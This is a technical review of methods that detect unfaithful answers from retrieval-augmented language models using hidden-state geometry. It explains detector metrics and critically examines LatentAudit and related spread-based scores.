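# Reading the faithfulness of language model answers from residual-stream geometry

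## Faithfulness, hidden states and how detectors are scored

Faithfulness monitoring is the automatic checking of a language model's answers against the documents that came with the question. For example, a hospital may give a model its guidelines and let staff ask questions about them. The answers usually read fluently, even where the model has added a detail that the documents lack or got one of them wrong. Some monitors look for these errors in the vectors (long lists of numbers) that a language model computes as it reads or writes an answer. The arrangement of these vectors may differ between answers that keep to the documents and answers that don't. Since a model computes vectors anyway when it writes, such a check could in principle finish within a normal request.

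### Faithful answers and true answers

Suppose a user asks, "What should I know about the Eiffel Tower?", and the system supplies one passage as evidence: "The Eiffel Tower in Paris opened in 1889. It is 350 metres tall." The year is right and the height is wrong, since the tower measures 330 metres. Four possible answers:

| Answer | Support in the passage | True of the world |
|---|---|---|
| It opened in 1889. | Yes | Yes |
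| It is 350 metres tall. | Yes | No |
| Gustave Eiffel's company built it. | None: the builder is absent | Yes |
| It opened in 1925. | None: the passage contradicts it | No |

An answer is faithful when the supplied evidence supports every claim in it, whether or not that evidence is right. It is factual when its claims are true. An answer is unsupported if the evidence contradicts or does not contain at least one of its claims, so the claims about the builder and the year 1925 both make an answer unsupported. A true claim can also be unsupported. "It is 330 metres tall" corrects the height in the passage and therefore contradicts the evidence, so a perfect faithfulness monitor would flag it but accept an answer that repeated the passage's wrong height.

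Researchers often call all of this "hallucination", but they differ in how they divide it up. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues distinguished two kinds in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization* (2020). Intrinsic hallucinations misrepresent material in the document, and extrinsic ones add material that a reader could not infer from it. Their annotators found hallucinations in more than 70% of one-sentence news summaries, and over 90% of the extrinsic ones were erroneous, so missing support was a good sign that a claim from those older systems was false. Maynez and colleagues still argued that a summariser may add background knowledge if the result is true.

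*RAGTruth* (Niu, Wu and colleagues, 2024) applies the stricter rule to systems that answer from supplied documents. It labels content the documents don't mention as hallucination even if it may be true, on the grounds that models often get detailed facts wrong and their knowledge goes out of date. An extra tag on such content lets other researchers count it differently. In FaithBench, a set of human-labelled summaries, annotators labelled it "Benign". *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards* (Tamber, Bao and colleagues, 2025) left the Benign cases out when testing detectors on FaithBench, whereas the original evaluation counted them as consistent with the source. The sentence about Eiffel's company is therefore an error under some schemes but not others, so a detector's measured accuracy depends on the scheme.

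A passage can support a sentence that uses different words. For example, "It opened in the nineteenth century" follows from the passage. But "It opened a hundred years after the French Revolution began" follows only if the reader already knows when the Revolution began. *The Gray Zone of Faithfulness* (2025) puts sentences that depend on outside knowledge in a separate category. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (2026) instructs a model that judges single sentences to ignore outside knowledge and reject any added detail, "even a plausible one".

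*Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (2025) describes a second sense of "faithful", in which stated reasoning accurately represents the process inside the model that produced the answer. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) applies this sense to citations and requires a causal link between the cited text and the answer.

### Why retrieval leaves unsupported answers

Most systems that answer from documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). The system searches a document store for passages related to the question, puts them in the prompt with the question, and has a language model write the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. In the notation of *Faithfulness-Aware Uncertainty Quantification for Fact-Checking the Output of Retrieval Augmented Generation* (2025), the model draws token yₜ from the distribution p(yₜ | y₁ … yₜ₋₁, x, r), where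 x is the question and r the retrieved passages.

The passages enter this formula only as a condition. They change the probabilities of tokens, but nothing in the sampling step excludes a token that has no source in r. Knowledge from training also shapes these probabilities. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026), an entry in a contest on scientific question answering, attributes the higher text-overlap scores of unconstrained frontier models to this knowledge rather than to the retrieved context. Models can also produce unsupported claims by misreading the passages. For example, Niu and colleagues saw models interpret an empty field in a business record as "no".

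Stronger models still hallucinate even with retrieval. In *HalluHard*, Fan, Delsad and colleagues (2026) asked models questions on law, medicine, research and coding over several turns, required citations, and checked whether the cited material supported the text. The best configuration they tested, Claude Opus 4.5 with web search, had a hallucination rate of about 30%. Vectara, which sells detection software, tested models on an easier task, summarising one supplied article. It reported a rate of 13.6% for Gemini 3 Pro shortly after that model's release, and rates above 10% for GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok-4. Vectara's own detector labelled the summaries, so these rates include its errors.

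### The residual stream and its geometry

Inside the model, every token position has a vector of d numbers. In the models that Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, examined, d runs from 2,048 to 5,120. The vector passes through a stack of layers, several dozen in models of this size, and each layer adds something to it. The running total is the residual stream, and its value at one token and one layer is a hidden state. Yu, Xing and Han (2026), in *LatentAudit*, give the update, which in shortened notation and without the rescaling steps of real models is:

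hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + mₗ

Here hₗ₋₁ is the hidden state the layer receives. The attention output aₗ is a weighted mixture of information from this token's position and all earlier ones, including those of the retrieved passages. The term mₗ is the output of a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small network that processes each position's hₗ₋₁ + aₗ separately.

If each vector had only two numbers, a layer might receive (1.0, 2.0). Attention adds (0.5, −1.0), giving (1.5, 1.0). The MLP computes (−0.3, 0.4) from that sum and adds it to the stream, so the layer outputs (1.2, 1.4). After the last layer, a final matrix converts the vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary.

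Attention is the only step that carries information from one position to another, so any effect the evidence has on an answer token must come through attention. Yu and colleagues cite earlier work that locates much of a model's factual knowledge in the MLP updates of the middle and later layers. But attention also moves remembered facts that MLPs wrote at earlier positions, so attention updates can carry both evidence and memory. The equation shows that contributions from both sources end up in one sum. Whether anyone can tell from that sum which source an answer rests on is an empirical question.

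"Geometry" here means treating each hidden state as a point in d-dimensional space. A 100-token answer in a 32-layer model gives 3,200 points. A monitor can measure the distance between these points and a point that represents the evidence, or look for a direction along which unsupported answers lie further out than faithful ones. Other methods use the spread of a set of points, or the path that a token's vector takes from layer to layer. Many methods begin by pooling the hidden states of several tokens, which combines them into one vector, usually by averaging. Every method produces a single score for the answer, which the monitor compares with a threshold.

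The hidden states can come from the generator, which is the model that wrote the answer, or from a separate observer model that reads the finished text. An observer model is useful when the generator is behind a commercial interface that returns only text.

### Detectors that read only text

Geometric monitors compete with methods that don't use the model's internal states. The most direct is a judge model, a second language model that is given the question, the evidence and the answer and asked whether the evidence supports the answer. SelfCheckGPT has the generator answer the same prompt several more times and treats a claim as suspect if the other answers don't support it. Yu and colleagues sampled ten extra answers, and Niu and colleagues sampled three. This method misses mistakes that the generator makes every time.

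Entailment models such as MiniCheck and AlignScore are classifiers, usually much smaller than a judge, that estimate whether a source text implies a claim. Token-level classifiers such as LettuceDetect mark the words in an answer that lack support. They are fast, but Rathmayr and colleagues warn that they rely on surface evidence and can miss a fluent paraphrase of something the source never contained.

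None of these is reliable enough to serve as a reference for the others. Tamber and colleagues tested trained detectors and prompted judges on four human-labelled collections, and every method averaged below 78% balanced accuracy (the mean of the accuracy on supported and on unsupported texts, for which guessing gives 50%). Their strongest judges, GPT-4o and o3-mini, are no longer recent, but Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, still found ample room for improvement, with a plain judge model competitive with more elaborate detectors. Judges also disagree with one another. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) reports that one method of rewriting unsupported claims reduced the share of hallucinatory answers by 28.4 percentage points with a Qwen model as judge, 20.9 with Llama and 1.5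 with Gemma, although all three judged the same answers.

### RAGTruth

That leaves human labels, and RAGTruth has become a common source of them. Niu and colleagues gave 2,965 inputs to six generators (GPT-3.5-turbo, GPT-4, three sizes of Llama 2 and Mistral-7B-Instruct) and collected 17,790 responses. Each generator answered 989 everyday questions using three retrieved passages per question, described 1,033 businesses from structured records and customer reviews, and summarised 943 news articles. The generators made their errors without being told to. Many other collections use constructed negatives, made by editing the text or telling a model to hallucinate, and Chen and colleagues found such errors easier to detect than natural ones.

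Two annotators independently marked the exact words in each response that lacked support. In one example, the source recommends 3D ultrasound scans between weeks 20 and 32 of pregnancy, with the best pictures between weeks 24 and 30. The response gave the time for the best pictures as "between 20 and 32 weeks", which is wrong even though its numbers all appear in the source. The annotators agreed on 91.8% of whole responses but only 78.8% of marked spans, and a third review followed where they differed considerably. Most detectors need just one label per response, so researchers count a response as unsupported if it contains any marked span.

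By that count, 43.1% of the responses are unsupported, with rates of 29.1% in question answering and 68.6% in the business descriptions, where some of the errors result from the rule that an empty field does not mean "no". Most of the marked content was absent from the source rather than contradicted by it. On the 450 inputs that Niu and colleagues set aside for testing, GPT-4 produced unsupported content in 9.3% of its responses and Mistral-7B-Instruct, the weakest generator, in 55.8%. Over the whole corpus, GPT-4's rate was 13.7% (406 of 2,965). All six generators date from 2023, so these percentages are weak evidence about current models, but the labels can still be used to test whether a detector finds errors that people found.

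### AUROC, F1 and calibration

Suppose that a monitor gives six answers a risk score between 0 and 1, and that human annotators have labelled the same answers:

| Answer | Risk score | Human label |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | Unsupported |
| B | 0.75 | Faithful |
| C | 0.60 | Unsupported |
| D | 0.40 | Unsupported |
| E | 0.30 | Faithful |
| F | 0.10 | Faithful |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a randomly chosen unsupported answer scores higher than a randomly chosen faithful one. There are nine such pairs here. A scores higher than all three faithful answers, while C and D each score higher than E and F but not B. The unsupported answer therefore scores higher in seven of the nine pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.78. Random guessing would give 0.5 on average, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

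An alarm also needs a threshold. At 0.5 the monitor flags A, B and C. Two of its three flags are right, so its precision is 2/3, and it finds two of the three unsupported answers, so its recall is also 2/3. F1 combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 0.67. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 adds D to the flags and raises F1 to 0.86, although the monitor's scores for the answers haven't changed. A middling F1 can hide a large gap between precision and recall. When Niu and colleagues used GPT-4-turbo as a judge on RAGTruth, it reached a recall of 97.9% and a precision of 46.9%, for an F1 of 63.4%. It missed very few unsupported answers, but more than half of its alarms were false. Precision also depends on how common unsupported answers are among those the detector checks.

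Calibration is how well the scores work as probabilities. Among many answers scored near 0.7, about 70% should be unsupported. Expected calibration error is computed by grouping the answers by score and averaging the gaps between each group's average score and its actual share of unsupported answers, weighted by group size. Splitting the six answers at 0.5 gives an upper three with an average score of 0.75 and an unsupported share of 0.67, and a lower three with an average of 0.27 and a share of 0.33. The error is 0.075, although six answers are far too few for a reliable estimate.

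Halving every score leaves the order unchanged, so the AUROC stays at 0.78. But the highest score is now 0.45, so a threshold of 0.5 flags nothing, and the average score is 0.25 even though half of the answers are unsupported. A detector with a high AUROC can therefore miss every unsupported answer at a given threshold. Distances have no upper limit, so a distance of 14 can't be read as a probability until someone fits a conversion on labelled answers.

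## Measuring the distance between an answer and its evidence

A direct way to use geometry is to represent the answer and the evidence as one point each and use the distance between them as the risk score. LatentAudit, which Yu and colleagues released in April 2026, does this with a single formula. Its reported accuracy is close to that of GPT-4o as a judge, and the calculation takes under a millisecond. The distance might reflect how the model used its evidence, or it might mostly reflect how well the two texts match.

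### How LatentAudit computes its score

LatentAudit first picks eight tokens from the answer by TF-IDF (term frequency–inverse document frequency), a score that is high for words that are frequent in one text but rare across a collection. In "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality", the words "therapy" and "mortality" would rank above "the". LatentAudit then averages the hidden states of these tokens at one middle layer (layer 16 in Llama models, 15 in Mistral and 14 in Qwen). For Llama-3-8B, the result is a vector a of 4,096 numbers.

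On PubMedQA, a collection of biomedical questions with research abstracts as evidence, Yu and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.942 with eight tokens, 0.933 with four and 0.931 with 32. Using only the last token gives 0.884. One weakness of the selection rule is that TF-IDF ranks "not" low because the word is common, even though it can turn a supported claim into a contradicted one. "Not" can then affect the average only if attention has carried its effect into the hidden states of the selected words.

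The evidence takes a different route. A separate sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, converts the retrieved text into a vector e of 384 numbers. The encoder and the generator have no parameters in common, so nobody can compare their coordinates directly. LatentAudit therefore uses a linear map, v = We + b, to produce an evidence vector v with 4,096 numbers. Ridge regression finds the matrix W and the offset b by minimising

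Σᵢ ‖aᵢ − (Weᵢ + b)‖² + α‖W‖²

over a small calibration set, where the last term penalises large coefficients. (Yu and colleagues don't state the target of the regression. This formula assumes the obvious one, the answer vectors aᵢ.)

The risk score is the Mahalanobis distance between the two vectors:

D = √((a − v)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − v))

Here Σ is a covariance matrix, which records how much the vectors vary in each dimension and how the dimensions vary together. Its inverse gives more weight to gaps in directions where the vectors vary little. Suppose there are two dimensions, which vary independently with variances of 4 and 0.25. A gap of (2, 0) has a distance of √(2²/4) = 1. A gap of (0, 1.5) has a shorter ordinary length, but its distance is √(1.5²/0.25) = 3, because 1.5 is three standard deviations along the second axis. Yu and colleagues expect unsupported answers to drift in such low-variance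 directions.

In the last step, LatentAudit sets the threshold to the value that maximises Youden's J on the calibration set. J is the share of unsupported answers flagged minus the share of faithful answers flagged. Among the six scored answers in the previous section, a threshold of 0.5 flags two of the three unsupported answers and one of the three faithful ones, so J is 0.33. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 flags all three unsupported answers and still only one of the faithful ones, which raises J to 0.67.

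Mahalanobis distance is an older tool for recognising unfamiliar inputs. *Token-Level Density-Based Uncertainty Quantification Methods for Eliciting Truthfulness of Large Language Models* (Vazhentsev, Rvanova and colleagues, 2025) traces its use from image models in 2018 to text classifiers in 2021 and text generation in 2023. These methods measure how far an input is from the centre of some training data, so a large distance means the input is unlike that data. LatentAudit replaces the fixed centre with a point that depends on the evidence for each question.

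Vazhentsev and colleagues report that earlier methods of this kind, which typically average an answer into one vector first, did worse than trivial baselines at picking out bad generated answers. They instead compute a distance for every token at every layer, average the distances, and train a linear regression on the results. Averaging the vectors first can hide large distances, because two tokens displaced equally in opposite directions from the centre average to the centre itself. Yu and colleagues do average first, and report that scores were noisy for single tokens but stable for the average. Both groups may be right, since the first measured correctness and the second measured support, against different reference points.

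### Test data and results

Yu and colleagues built 2,000 examples from each of three collections: PubMedQA, HotpotQA (questions that need two Wikipedia paragraphs) and TriviaQA (general knowledge). Half the examples in each set are faithful. For the other half, they kept the question and replaced the evidence with a contradictory passage, so all the unsupported examples are artificial. They used 200 examples from each set to calibrate the monitor and the other 1,800 to test it.

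With Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, LatentAudit reached an AUROC of 0.942, compared with 0.948 for a GPT-4o judge and 0.871 for SelfCheckGPT. INSIDE and SAPLMA, two detectors that also use hidden states, reached 0.908 and 0.882 after training on the same 200 examples. Across five model families and the three collections, LatentAudit's AUROC ranged from 0.905 to 0.948.

According to the paper, the GPT-4o judge returned only "supported" or "unsupported". A detector with two possible outputs has an AUROC equal to its balanced accuracy, so the judge's AUROC of 0.948 would mean it was right 94.8% of the time on this balanced set. Its F1 would then have to be between 0.945 and 0.951, but the reported F1 is 0.881. Either the judge also produced a graded score that the paper doesn't describe, or one of the figures is wrong. An accuracy near 95% would also be far above what Tamber and colleagues measured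 for GPT-4o on human-labelled collections, probably because the constructed examples are much easier.

A second test covers more kinds of failure. Starting from 400 faithful examples in each of two collections, Yu and colleagues made four versions of each example. They illustrate these with one answer, "Yes, the therapy reduces mortality", and a threshold of about 5.4:

| Version | Evidence | Distance |
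|---|---|---|
| Faithful | "therapy significantly reduced mortality" | 3.2 |
| Contradicted | "therapy had no effect on mortality" | 7.8 |
| Retrieval miss (similar topic, wrong source) | "patients were treated with placebo" | 8.5 |
| Partial support | "therapy was evaluated in 100 patients" | 5.9 |

The monitor rejects the last three, as it should. (The paper calls the rejection of the partly supported answer a false positive, although its own label for that answer is "unsupported".)

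Over the whole test, AUROC ranged from 0.957 to 0.982 on PubMedQA and from 0.914 to 0.932 on HotpotQA. Partial support was the hardest to recognise in six of the eight model-dataset combinations. On HotpotQA, where the partial version drops one of the two paragraphs needed to answer the question, the AUROC for distinguishing faithful from partly supported answers was 0.8364 with Qwen-2.5 and 0.8205 with Llama-2. This may be the most relevant result for a deployed system, since finding only half of the necessary evidence is a common search failure.

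Some of these numbers are inconsistent. Yu and colleagues present the four-way test as the harder one, but with Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA it gives 0.998 for contradictions alone, compared with 0.942 in the main test. If the three unsupported groups are equal in size, the overall AUROC must equal the average of the AUROCs from the three separate comparisons. On PubMedQA it does, to within about 0.001, but on HotpotQA all four overall figures are 0.006 to 0.012 below the averages. The groups may be unequal, or the figures may come from different runs.

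It is also unclear how the negatives were made. The main text describes swapping the evidence, while an appendix describes creating contradictions by swapping a name or other entity in the answer. The appendix starts from 800 examples per collection, but a balanced set of 2,000 needs 1,000 faithful ones. It is also unclear what happened to the answer when the evidence was swapped. In the therapy example, the answer stays the same. If the researchers also kept the original hidden states, the answer vector is identical in all four rows, and every difference in distance comes from the sentence encoder. If they had the model write a new answer from the new passage, that passage would have supported some of the answers, and labeling those "unsupported" would be wrong. The test isolates how a mismatch affects the generator's hidden states only if they ran the old answer through the model again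 with the new evidence in the prompt.

Yu and colleagues tested transfer between domains by fitting the covariance and threshold on one collection and applying them to another. Calibrating on PubMedQA gave an AUROC of 0.916 on HotpotQA, and the reverse gave 0.902. They describe a loss of two to three points, but this compares each result with the AUROC on the collection that supplied the calibration data. Comparing with a monitor calibrated on the target collection is more useful, and gives a loss of 0.012 on HotpotQA (0.928 to 0.916) and 0.040 on PubMedQA (0.942 to 0.902). Yu and colleagues don't state whether the linear map also came from the other collection. Testing whether the threshold transfers would also require the rates of missed errors and false alarms at the old threshold, which AUROC doesn't measure.

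### How much the fitted map contributes

Yu and colleagues explain the results by saying that the evidence and the answer pass through the same residual stream, so a faithful answer stays close to the region defined by the evidence, while an unsupported answer moves away from it. But the evidence vector in their formula comes from the sentence encoder, not the residual stream, and the regression puts it near the answers.

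Their own comparison of different maps, again with Llama-3-8B on PubMedQA, gives some idea of how much this step matters:

| Map from encoder to model | AUROC on calibration examples | AUROC on new examples |
|---|---|---|
| No projection | 0.654 | 0.648 |
| Unsupervised alignment (PCA) | 0.785 | 0.778 |
| Canonical correlation (CCA) | 0.892 | 0.885 |
| Ridge regression | 0.948 | 0.942 |
| Two-layer network | 0.991 | 0.945 |

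PCA (principal component analysis) lines up the directions of greatest variation in each space without using information about which evidence belongs to which answer. CCA uses that information to find pairs of directions, one in each space, that vary together. The "no projection" result is hard to interpret, because a vector of 384 numbers can't be subtracted from one of 4,096, and the paper doesn't explain how it handles this mismatch.

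The unsupervised map is 0.278 better than guessing, and ridge regression is 0.442 better. A little over a third of the monitor's advantage over guessing therefore depends on fitting the map on matched examples. This weakens the claim that the distance exists in the model's geometry and only needs to be measured. It doesn't by itself discredit the method, since any comparison between two unrelated coordinate systems needs a conversion, and a conversion learned from data can reveal a real relationship.

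If the ridge regression is fitted to predict answer vectors, its prediction for new evidence is the average of the calibration answers plus a weighted sum of their deviations from that average. The weights depend on how the new evidence resembles the calibration evidence in the encoder's space. The "evidence vector" would then be a blend of calibration answer vectors, and the monitor would measure how closely a new answer resembles the answers that went with similar evidence. An answer about heart surgery will tend to pass this test when the evidence is about heart surgery. Topic can't fully explain the monitor's results, since it separates most retrieval misses from faithful answers even though the misses stay close to the topic. But the encoder may well supply the finer distinctions too.

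Yu and colleagues anticipate the objection that the map is really just a small judge. They reply that it is linear, that its AUROC hardly falls between calibration examples and new ones (0.948 to 0.942), and that more calibration data brings almost no gain. AUROC is 0.912 with 50 examples, 0.931 with 100, 0.942 with 200 and 0.943 with 1,000. (Elsewhere they report that halving the calibration set lowers AUROC by 0.003 on average, but here it drops by 0.011 from 200 examples to 100.) The small gap between calibration and new examples is good evidence that the map has not memorised individual examples. It is weaker evidence that the map does not rely on a shortcut, because the same editing procedure produced both sets, and any cue it left behind would work equally well on both.

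Their case against a more flexible map is even weaker, because the experiment doesn't show that a linear map generalises better. They describe "massive overfitting" by the two-layer network, which does fall from 0.991 on the calibration examples to 0.945 on new ones, but that is still slightly better than ridge regression's 0.942. The difference is smaller than the variation of about 0.01 that they report for LatentAudit on this task, so the two are best treated as tied. A linear map is still a sensible choice because it is simpler.

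### What 200 examples reveal about 4,096 dimensions

A separate problem with the Mahalanobis formula is estimating Σ. A covariance matrix for 4,096 dimensions has more than eight million distinct entries, and LatentAudit estimates it from 200 examples. Once their mean is subtracted, 200 vectors span at most 199 dimensions, so the sample covariance S has a rank of at most 199 and zero variance in at least 3,897 directions. The formula divides by variance, so the distance can't be computed with S in place of Σ.

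This is a standard difficulty in statistics, and *Spectrum Estimation* (2014) is one of several works on the case where the dimension exceeds the sample size. LatentAudit uses a remedy from Ledoit and Wolf (2004), in *A well-conditioned estimator for large-dimensional covariance matrices*, who replaced S with a mixture:

Σ̂ = (1 − λ)S + λμI

Here, I is the identity matrix, which has equal variance in every direction; μ is the average variance in S; and λ is a number between 0 and 1 that the method estimates from the data. This is called shrinkage because it pulls extreme variances towards the average. The resulting matrix is invertible, and inverting it doesn't greatly amplify errors in the estimate.

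Shrinkage also changes what the distance measures. In the two-dimensional example, the variances were 4 and 0.25, with an average of 2.125. With λ = 0.5, the variances become 3.06 and 1.19. The distance for the gap (2, 0) rises from 1 to 1.14, and the distance for the gap (0, 1.5) falls from 3 to 1.38. The second distance is now 1.2 times the first, down from three times.

In the full space, the squared distance splits into two parts. Within the 199 directions that the calibration examples cover, the monitor divides each squared gap by a shrunken variance. In the remaining 3,897 directions it divides by the same constant, λμ, so that part is a squared Euclidean distance with a fixed scale. The calibration examples contain no information about which of those remaining directions faithful answers vary along more. The geometric explanation depends on drift "along low-variance directions", but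 for 95% of the dimensions the low variance is an assumption built into the estimator. A coarser version of the explanation can still hold, because the 199 directions probably include most of those in which answers vary strongly, and λμ is the smallest variance in the mixture, so the monitor does give extra weight to movement outside them.

That extra weight may have little to do with the evidence. If the map is a regression onto calibration answers, every evidence vector lies within the span of those answers. In the other 3,897 directions, the gap between answer and evidence then depends only on the answer vector, and it measures how unusual the new answer is compared with the calibration answers. The evidence can still affect the answer vector indirectly, through the generator's attention to the passages in the prompt. But this part of the score is close to the older use of Mahalanobis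 distance to detect unfamiliar inputs.

The estimator of Ledoit and Wolf minimises the expected squared error in the covariance matrix as samples and dimensions grow together, but this does not guarantee that it separates faithful answers from unsupported ones well. A simple check would be to replace Σ̂ with the identity matrix, keep the ridge map, and see how far the AUROC falls. Yu and colleagues call Euclidean distance "a poor separator", but their published comparisons, which vary the map, the pooling and the number of examples, do not test that replacement.

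### Text without hidden states, and hidden states without an encoder

Yu and colleagues don't report a text-only control, which is the most informative missing experiment. It would keep the evidence encoder, the ridge regression, the covariance estimate and the threshold rule, but replace the answer's hidden states with the sentence encoder's vector for the answer. If the AUROC stayed near 0.94, the generator's hidden states would be adding nothing. INSIDE and SAPLMA can't serve as this control because they don't use the encoder's representation of the evidence, and that difference alone might explain LatentAudit's lead over them.

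The nearest substitute is an experiment in *The Semantic Illusion* (Sinha, 2025), which combined three scores computed from text: the similarity between sentence-encoder vectors for the answer and the evidence, an entailment model's output, and the share of words in the answer with no close match in the evidence. Sinha set the threshold to catch about 95% of the unsupported answers in each collection. On Natural Questions, where he made the unsupported answers by swapping in answers to other questions, the combined score flagged no faithful answers. Faithful answers scored around 0.11 and swapped ones around 0.49, with no overlap.

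On 300 examples from RAGTruth, which contains natural errors, the same method flagged 94.5% of the unsupported answers but also 87.7% of the faithful ones. Flagging 94.5% of all answers at random would do only slightly worse. On HaluEval, a collection of answers written by ChatGPT, the method flagged every faithful answer. Sinha concludes that similarity measures in general can't detect realistic errors, which is a broad conclusion to draw from a few off-the-shelf models. The contrast still matters for LatentAudit, because text alone was enough for a perfect result on one set of constructed negatives. LatentAudit's contradictions are subtler than answers taken from other questions, so a text-only control might do less well on them.

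The opposite experiment removes the outside encoder. Oblovatny, Kuleshova and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic distances-based hallucination detection in LLMs with RAG*, compare the vectors of the prompt's tokens with those of the answer's tokens inside one model. This is a closer test of the idea that faithful answers stay near their evidence, since both sets of vectors really do come from the same model. Instead of averaging each set into a point, they treat each as a cloud and compute the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD):

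MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are prompt tokens, y and y′ are answer tokens, and k is a similarity that falls from 1 towards 0 as two vectors move apart. If the average similarity is 0.6 within the prompt, 0.7 within the answer and 0.4 between prompt and answer, the result is 0.6 + 0.7 − 0.8 = 0.5. If the average similarity between prompt and answer is 0.65 instead, the result is 0, as it would be if the two sets of vectors had the same distribution. The researchers compare the measured value with 2,048 randomised values so that long and short answers get comparable scores. They use labelled examples to choose up to six attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention layer), repeat the comparison for each head and average the results.

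With Mistral-7B, the method of Oblovatny and colleagues reached an AUROC of 0.93 on answers to questions from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, with labels from GPT-4o. On the human-labelled answers in RAGTruth, it reached 0.69 for question answering and 0.60 for news summaries. With Llama-2-13B, it scored 0.94 on SQuAD and 0.65 and 0.55 on the same two parts of RAGTruth. Maximum entropy, a much simpler score based on the model's uncertainty about each token, did about as well on RAGTruth with Mistral-7B, at 0.68 and 0.60.

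Models wrote the answers in both collections, so constructed negatives can't explain this gap. RAGTruth has longer contexts and answers, and an answer can stay close to its prompt overall while getting one detail wrong. The source of the labels may also matter. When both points come from the same model and people supply the labels, distance from the prompt only weakly separates faithful answers from unsupported ones.

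Oblovatny and colleagues report two further results that bear on LatentAudit. When they replaced the selected heads with whole-layer hidden states, the kind of vector LatentAudit uses, the SQuAD result fell from 0.93 to 0.83 with Mistral-7B and from 0.78 to 0.55 with Llama-2-7B. The result also depended on the dataset used to choose the heads. With heads chosen on SNLI, a collection of sentence pairs labelled for entailment, Mistral-7B still reached 0.86 on SQuAD. With heads chosen on MNLI, a similar collection, it reached 0.41, which is worse than guessing. Closeness between evidence and answer seems to depend heavily on which vectors one compares, and a method that needs labelled examples to find the right ones is somewhat like a trained classifier.

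### Missing details and stated limits

Rebuilding LatentAudit would require guessing at several details. The method section places the measurement at the layer immediately before the final conversion to token probabilities, which is layer 32 in Llama-3-8B, but the list of settings gives layer 16. Layer 16 is probably the one used, since Yu and colleagues argue elsewhere that the last layers lose the structure the monitor needs. The method section also describes pooling over the whole answer, while the settings specify eight selected tokens.

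The scale of the distance is just as unclear. The therapy example has a threshold of about 5.4, but the plotted distances for the same collection end at 1.4. When Yu and colleagues repeated the calibration on 200 resampled sets, the PubMedQA threshold varied with a standard deviation of 0.063. That is about 1% of a threshold of 5.4, but at least 4.5% of one that fits on the plot. Neither range is expected in theory. If Σ were the true covariance of the gaps and their average were zero, the average squared distance would equal the number of dimensions, and a typical distance would be about 64. Shrinkage or a rescaling step that the paper leaves out could lower this. The scoring module in the described code also differs from the paper's method, because it computes cosine similarity rather than this distance.

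Yu and colleagues acknowledge several limits. The monitor needs access to hidden states, so it can't directly check a model that returns only text. They tested models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and expect the separation to be sharper in larger ones, but leave that question open. Very short answers also cause errors, because a single token gives a poor summary. An answer that faithfully repeats false material planted in the document store will pass. They suggest accepting only passages whose digital fingerprints match trusted documents. This would stop tampering after approval, but a mistake in an approved document would still get through.

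The paper describes a Python package for loading models, extracting hidden states, computing the score and rebuilding the test sets, but doesn't link to it. As of October 2026, there is no sign of a public copy, a later version of the paper or an independent replication. Other researchers therefore can't check which layer produced the reported figures or run a text-only control on the same examples.

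## Scores computed from the spread of hidden states and from what each layer adds

LatentAudit must fit a map between two unrelated coordinate systems before it can compare an answer with its evidence. Other scores need no such map, because researchers write the formulas by hand and apply them to numbers the generator already computes. Some formulas measure how widely an answer's token vectors spread out. Others estimate how much the model relied on the supplied passages and how much on what it memorised in training.

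### The spread of token vectors

Suppose an answer has m tokens, and the rows of a matrix H are their hidden states at one layer. The Gram matrix G = HHᵀ contains the dot product of every pair of tokens. Its eigenvalues λ₁ … λₘ measure how far the set of vectors extends along m perpendicular directions. LLM-Check, a detection method from 2024, introduced the hidden score, which averages their logarithms:

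HS = (1/m) log det G = (1/m) Σᵢ log λᵢ

The determinant of G is the square of the volume that the token vectors span, so the score is high when the vectors are long and point in different directions. Hallucinations are supposed to come with larger volumes.

Matrix entropy comes from research on how much information hidden states contain. It starts from the same eigenvalues but converts them to shares of their total, qᵢ = λᵢ / Σⱼ λⱼ:

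ME = −Σᵢ qᵢ log qᵢ

For example, two tokens with the vectors (2, 0) and (0, 1) have a Gram matrix with eigenvalues 4 and 1. The hidden score is (log 4 + log 1)/2 = 0.69. The eigenvalues' shares of their sum are 0.8 and 0.2, which gives a matrix entropy of 0.50, compared with a maximum of 0.69 for two equal shares. Doubling the length of both vectors raises the eigenvalues to 16 and 4 and the hidden score to 2.08, but leaves the matrix entropy at 0.50.

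LLM-Check's other measure, the attention score, uses the attention weights instead of the hidden states. In each attention head, a token's weights over itself and all earlier tokens add up to 1. The attention score averages the logarithm of the weight on the token itself, over m tokens and n heads:

AS = (1/mn) Σᵢ Σⱼ log Aᵢ(j, j)

A token that keeps half of the weight contributes −0.69, and one that keeps a tenth contributes −2.30. Higher scores are again supposed to indicate hallucination. None of these three formulas has a term for the evidence, so the passages can influence the scores only through their effect on the answer's hidden states and attention weights.

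INSIDE, one of the detectors that Yu and colleagues compared with LatentAudit, measures the spread of whole answers rather than tokens. The generator answers the same prompt K times, and INSIDE takes one hidden-state vector from each answer. Its EigenScore is

EigenScore = (1/K) log det(C + αI)

where C is the K × K covariance matrix of the answers and α is a small constant that keeps the determinant above zero. Answers with the same meaning should have similar vectors and therefore a low score. Like SelfCheckGPT, this method misses an error that the generator repeats every time.

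INSIDE's AUROC of 0.908 in the comparison with LatentAudit came from constructed examples. Its AUROC was lower on the natural errors in RAGTruth. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) reports 0.60 to 0.66 with three Llama models, and *LUMINA* (Yeh, Li and Mallick, 2025) reports 0.55 to 0.63 with four models. The implementations may differ, but the other comparisons between constructed and natural errors also show lower scores on natural errors.

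### What the spread responds to

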